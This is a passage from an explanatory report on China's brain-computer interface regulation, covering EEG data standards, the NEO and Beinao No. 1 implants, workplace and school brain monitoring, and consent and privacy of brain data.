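The standard covers the data, so a company has to show separately that its algorithm works and that patients benefit. For example, a firm could make clean, complete and correctly labelled recordings of 200 healthy students, but a decoder trained on them might fail on a 70-year-old whose stroke has changed her brain rhythms. None of the coverage explains whether the standard sets requirements for the age or health of the people in a dataset, or gives its numerical limits for noise or missing data.

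A network can also learn a shortcut from high-quality data, as Jayalath and Parker Jones's network did with word timing, and inspecting the recordings would not reveal the shortcut.

For uMR ShenGuan, the more obvious gap is that the standard covers EEG, not fMRI. An fMRI decoder would fall outside it, and so, apparently, would fMRI scans used to train an EEG decoder. The EEG data from that training could fall within it, but would then have difficulty meeting the standard, because interference from the scanner can remain after cleaning. ISO/IEC's *Data format for non-invasive brain information collection* (2026), an international specification, does include fMRI, along with EEG and two other methods. It specifies how laboratories should organise and name their data, which is useful for sharing scans between the innovation alliance's hospitals, but a correctly formatted scan can still be blurred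 or mislabelled.

The NMPA had issued two BCI standards before this one, both in September 2025. One defines terms and took effect in January 2026. The other sets out how to test whether an implanted stimulator senses brain signals and responds to them properly. China Food and Drug News, in an article republished by the news site Sina, reports ten national standards and three more industry standards in preparation. The industry ministry's draft guide sets a target of at least 40 new or revised standards by 2028, according to People's Daily Online.

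### The first implant on the market

The regulators have better evidence for medical uses than for the others. The best-known product is NEO, an implant that Neuracle Technology developed with researchers at Tsinghua University. The NMPA registered it on 13 March 2026. The system detects when a paralysed person tries to close a hand, then closes the hand with a robotic glove.

Four months later, on 13 July, surgeons at Huashan Hospital in Shanghai implanted the first NEO that a doctor had prescribed outside a trial. A car accident ten years earlier had injured the patient's spinal cord, and the patient could no longer grip properly. Ordinary rehabilitation had stopped helping. Fudan University, which the hospital belongs to, reports in *World’s First* (2026) that the signals were stable and of high quality during the operation. That shows the implant was recording, but it was too early to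 know how much the patient would benefit.

Many reports, including Chu's *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology* (2026) and Li's, call NEO the world's first "invasive" BCI on the market. Space Daily's *China approved the world's first commercial brain implant before Neuralink* (2026) also uses the word, although according to its headline the sensors rest on the brain's protective membrane (the dura) without piercing the cortex. NEO is therefore semi-invasive in the stricter sense, and the word "invasive" may wrongly suggest threads in the brain, like those of Neuralink's device.

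Because NEO's eight contacts sit outside the dura, they can't injure neurons directly, and the dura remains a barrier against infection. However, each contact picks up the combined activity of many neurons. This signal is enough to detect an attempt to grasp, but probably far from enough to decode speech with a large vocabulary.

The "world's first" claim also depends on how a BCI is defined. The FDA approved the RNS System, the epilepsy stimulator, in 2013, and the title of the NMPA's 2025 standard describes closed-loop implanted stimulators as devices that use BCI technology. If the RNS System counts as a BCI, NEO is the first implant on the market that lets a paralysed person control an external device.

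### How strong the evidence for NEO is

Huashan Hospital and 11 other institutions tested NEO on 32 patients before its approval, according to China Daily. The press reports of the first prescription don't give hand-function scores from that trial or describe a control group.

The Tsinghua team's 2024 preprint gives the most detailed public results, from one man with a complete spinal cord injury who used the system at home for nine months. The system scored 0.91 for detecting his attempts to grasp, where 1 means no missed attempts and no false detections, and he succeeded in every test of moving objects with the glove. He also improved by 27 points on a 57-point test of arm and hand function and could hold some objects without the glove. People with long-standing complete injuries rarely recover so much on their own. But he also trained hard for months, and with only one patient it is hard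 to separate the effect of the implant from that of the practice.

A trial of 32 people can establish that a device helps if the effect is large. A man who couldn't lift a cup before and can lift it with the glove doesn't need a control group to prove the difference. Recovery without the glove is another matter and does need one. The trial is also small for finding rare harms. Even if none of the 32 patients had a serious complication, the true rate could be as high as about 9%:

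upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/32) ≈ 0.09

This is the highest complication rate at which 32 patients in a row would still have no complications 5% of the time. Doctors will need records from hundreds of patients over several years to estimate the rate more precisely. China Economic Net likewise lists long-term stability, consistent benefit and cost among what companies still have to show.

The insurance code that NEO received in March lets hospitals buy it and bill for it, but doesn't by itself oblige the state scheme to pay. The cover reported in July came from 沪惠保, a low-cost commercial policy for Shanghai residents, according to a headline in 第一财经. Patients elsewhere may have to pay most of the bill themselves.

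### Beinao No. 1 and its conflicting numbers

Beinao No. 1, which the Chinese Institute for Brain Research developed with the company 芯智达, also rests on the dura. It has 128 channels, compared with NEO's eight, on a film less than half the size of a palm. Luo told 傅 (2026), of the *China Securities Journal*, that it has helped patients with spinal injuries, stroke and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis regain movement or speech, and that the product itself had caused no serious side effects.

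The number of patients is uncertain. In May 2026, Luo reported 20 implantations and more than 60,000 hours of safe operation. Around the end of June, the neurosurgeon Zhao Jizong reported 16 implantations and more than 55,000 hours, according to Global Times' *China's Beinao No.1 BCI System Completes 16 Implantations* (2026). The later figures are lower, although cumulative totals can't fall. If 20 devices had run around the clock for those six weeks, they would have added about 20,000 hours.

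Zhao may have used older figures, or counted only the patients in a formal trial while Luo included earlier experimental ones. Either explanation is harmless, but the difference affects the complication rate, since one serious infection would be 5% of 20 patients and 6.3% of 16. A public trial register with the date of each operation would resolve the discrepancy. The developers plan 36 implantations in 2026 and trials in qualified hospitals nationwide in 2027.

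傅 also describes a paralysed patient who received Beinao No. 1 together with a spinal cord stimulator. After a year, doctors reclassified the injury from complete to incomplete. The stimulator may explain much of the improvement, since researchers elsewhere have restored some movement with spinal stimulation and without a brain implant.

*China’s first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway* (Qi, 2026) reports that the NMPA's evaluation centre has accepted another implant, from the Shanghai company NeuroXess, for special review. Its electrodes lie beneath the dura, closer to the neurons than NEO's. The special review is faster than the standard one, but NeuroXess still has to complete its trials.

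Non-invasive devices may reach more patients sooner. Xiangyu Medical, a member of the alliance behind uMR ShenGuan, had registered two EEG recorders by May 2026 and applied to register more than ten BCI rehabilitation devices, its chairman told 傅. He added that more than twenty provinces had set prices that hospitals can charge for BCI services. Without a set price, a hospital has trouble billing for the treatment.

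### Monitoring workers

Outside medicine, the plan supports industrial uses most strongly. The regulators want to "promote" monitoring of workers' vital signs, brain-controlled robots, close cooperation between people and machines, and training in simulators. They use the weaker verb "explore" for education, smart homes and assisted driving. Wang Peng told Li that starting with medicine is more practical and that industrial and consumer uses could be a second source of growth.

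The best argument for monitoring workers is safety. A crane operator who dozes off can kill someone, and tired people are poor judges of their own tiredness. Slower EEG rhythms become stronger with drowsiness, so a headband could in principle raise an alarm before the operator's eyes close. Mass-producing headbands for factories might also make EEG equipment cheaper for hospitals.

This is hard to do reliably for a person whose data wasn't used to train the software. Jian Cui and colleagues in Singapore trained a network on a single EEG channel from drivers in a simulator and tested it on other drivers. It distinguished alert from drowsy periods with about 73% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Calibrating the software for each worker would help, but it would require recording every worker's EEG while they were drowsy.

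Even a much better detector would raise many false alarms, because most workers are awake. The share of alarms that are correct is

correct share = s × p / [s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)]

Here p is the share of workers who are dangerously drowsy, s is the share of drowsy workers the detector catches, and c is the share of alert workers it does not flag. Suppose 2% of 1,000 workers are drowsy and both s and c are 90%. The detector catches 18 of the 20 drowsy workers but also flags 98 alert ones, so only about 16% of its alarms are correct. That may be acceptable if an alarm leads to a five-minute break, but if it leads to a lost bonus, 98 alert workers lose money by mistake.

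Claims that brain monitoring has succeeded in Chinese workplaces have been hard to check. In 2018 the *South China Morning Post* reported that the power company State Grid Zhejiang credited brain-monitoring caps with about 2 billion yuan of extra profit. The company didn't publish a comparison with similar workers who had no caps, and many other factors affect its profits.

### Schools, homes and cars

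In 2019, a school in Jinhua, Zhejiang province, tried EEG headbands on its pupils. A light on the headband changed colour with the child's supposed level of attention, and the teacher could see the scores. The local education authorities suspended the trial after a public outcry. Apart from the privacy concerns, it is unclear what the scores mean, because a child working out a problem and a child worrying about her headband may both score as "attentive" when measured with a few electrodes on the forehead.

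Schools might instead use EEG to train attention through feedback. The best evidence comes from children and adults with ADHD, who have the most to gain. In December 2024 Samuel Westwood and colleagues combined 38 randomised trials with 2,472 participants. When the people rating the symptoms probably didn't know who had received the training, the benefit was close to zero. This doesn't rule out a benefit for some pupils, but schools would be buying headbands without good evidence that the training works.

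Smart-home control is technically easier, because the flickering symbols that work well for spelling by EEG could also be used to switch on a lamp. This could give someone who can't speak or move hours of independence each day. For everyone else, a light switch is faster and doesn't require a cap, so the market regulators might help most by treating smart-home control as assistive technology instead of a consumer gadget.

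In cars, a BCI could detect that a driver is drowsy or about to brake. Stefan Haufe and colleagues tested braking detection in 2011 with 18 people in a driving simulator. They could detect emergency braking from brain and leg-muscle signals about 130 milliseconds earlier than from the brake pedal. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels 3.6 metres in that time, enough to prevent some collisions or make them less severe.

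False alarms are again the obstacle. If the software checks the signals ten times a second and is wrong once in 10,000 checks, it will brake the car for no reason three or four times an hour. Engineers could require the car's radar to confirm the danger, but a car with good radar can often brake by itself. Reading the driver's brain would then help only when the driver sees something the car doesn't.

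An MRI scanner has no direct role in any of these uses, and it can't monitor people while they drive. But uMR ShenGuan could help engineers build a better drowsiness decoder in the laboratory by showing which EEG patterns accompany changes deep in the brain.

### Consent when the signal is involuntary

The stroke patient in Tianjin controls her interface by trying to make a fist, and can stop whenever she likes. A drowsiness monitor measures ongoing brain activity without the user doing anything on purpose, a type of interface that *Consent in flux*, a 2026 article on informed consent, calls *passive*. The wearer therefore can't withhold a signal the way she can decide not to type a message. Her only real protections are the choice of whether to wear the device and how the data is handled afterwards.

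Workers may not be free to refuse the headband. A driver who could lose shifts by refusing it hasn't meaningfully consented, even if he signed a form. A pupil whose whole class wears one is in a similar position.

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, offers some protection. Companies need a specific purpose for handling sensitive data and, as a rule, separate consent. The law lists examples of such data, including biometric and health information and anything about children under 14. Brain data isn't listed, but much of it would probably qualify, since the list is open-ended and EEG can reveal illness. Parents would have to consent for pupils under 14.

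The law leaves a gap in workers' protection, because an employer may handle their personal data without consent when this is necessary for managing staff under lawful company rules or a collective contract. It is unclear how far this exception applies to data as sensitive as EEG. A mining company might argue that monitoring its drivers is necessary for safety, and a court might agree. An office that wants to track its employees' attention would have a much weaker argument.

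China's national ethics guidelines for BCI research, from February 2024, are stricter in tone. They require informed consent and call for only moderate exploration of non-medical uses such as regulating attention, sleep and memory, under strict supervision and with a clear benefit. But because they cover only research, they do little to restrict a factory that buys finished headbands.

UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It advises against non-medical use on children, which is hard to reconcile with the interest in education expressed in the three-region plan. It also warns against using neurotechnology at work to monitor productivity or profile employees, and would permit only narrow monitoring of workers, with explicit consent and full transparency. The recommendation isn't binding, but the Chinese regulators could meet much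 of it by including its limits in the ethics standards they have promised, preferably before the demonstration projects begin.

### Who keeps the recordings

If EEG data is as scarce as Ming Dong says, companies and universities have a reason to collect as much as they can. A contest at the 2026 World Robot Conference shows how they might do so. Under its rules, teams of up to five recruit volunteers, record their resting EEG with an ear-worn device, both with eyes open and with eyes closed, and upload the files. Once recordings meet a quality threshold, teams earn more points for more data. The organisers intend to turn the results into an open research resource.

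The rules require informed consent and anonymous data, and an open dataset would help small laboratories that can't afford to record thousands of people. Anonymity is hard to guarantee, though. In 2014 Daria La Rocca and colleagues correctly identified all 108 people in a study from the pattern of connections between their brain regions, using resting EEG recorded with eyes open and closed. They used 64 electrodes and compared recordings from the same session, so identification would be less accurate with an ear-worn device months later. But methods improve, and people can't change their brain rhythms if their data is exposed.

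Commercial interest in brain data adds to the pressure. *神经数据:数字时代的新“富矿”* (刘, 2026) counts at least 30 non-invasive neurotechnology products on sale to consumers worldwide and describes brain data as a resource for personalised medicine and targeted advertising. A company that sells a sleep headband could later train a model on the recordings and learn things from them that neither the company nor the customer had in mind when the customer agreed.

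The NMPA's dataset standard covers storage and access, which should help with medical devices, but it doesn't apply to headbands sold without a medical claim. Market regulators could require the makers of such products to process the signal on the device and delete the raw recording. A drowsiness alarm needs only the last minute or so of EEG, so an employer has no safety reason to keep a year of it.
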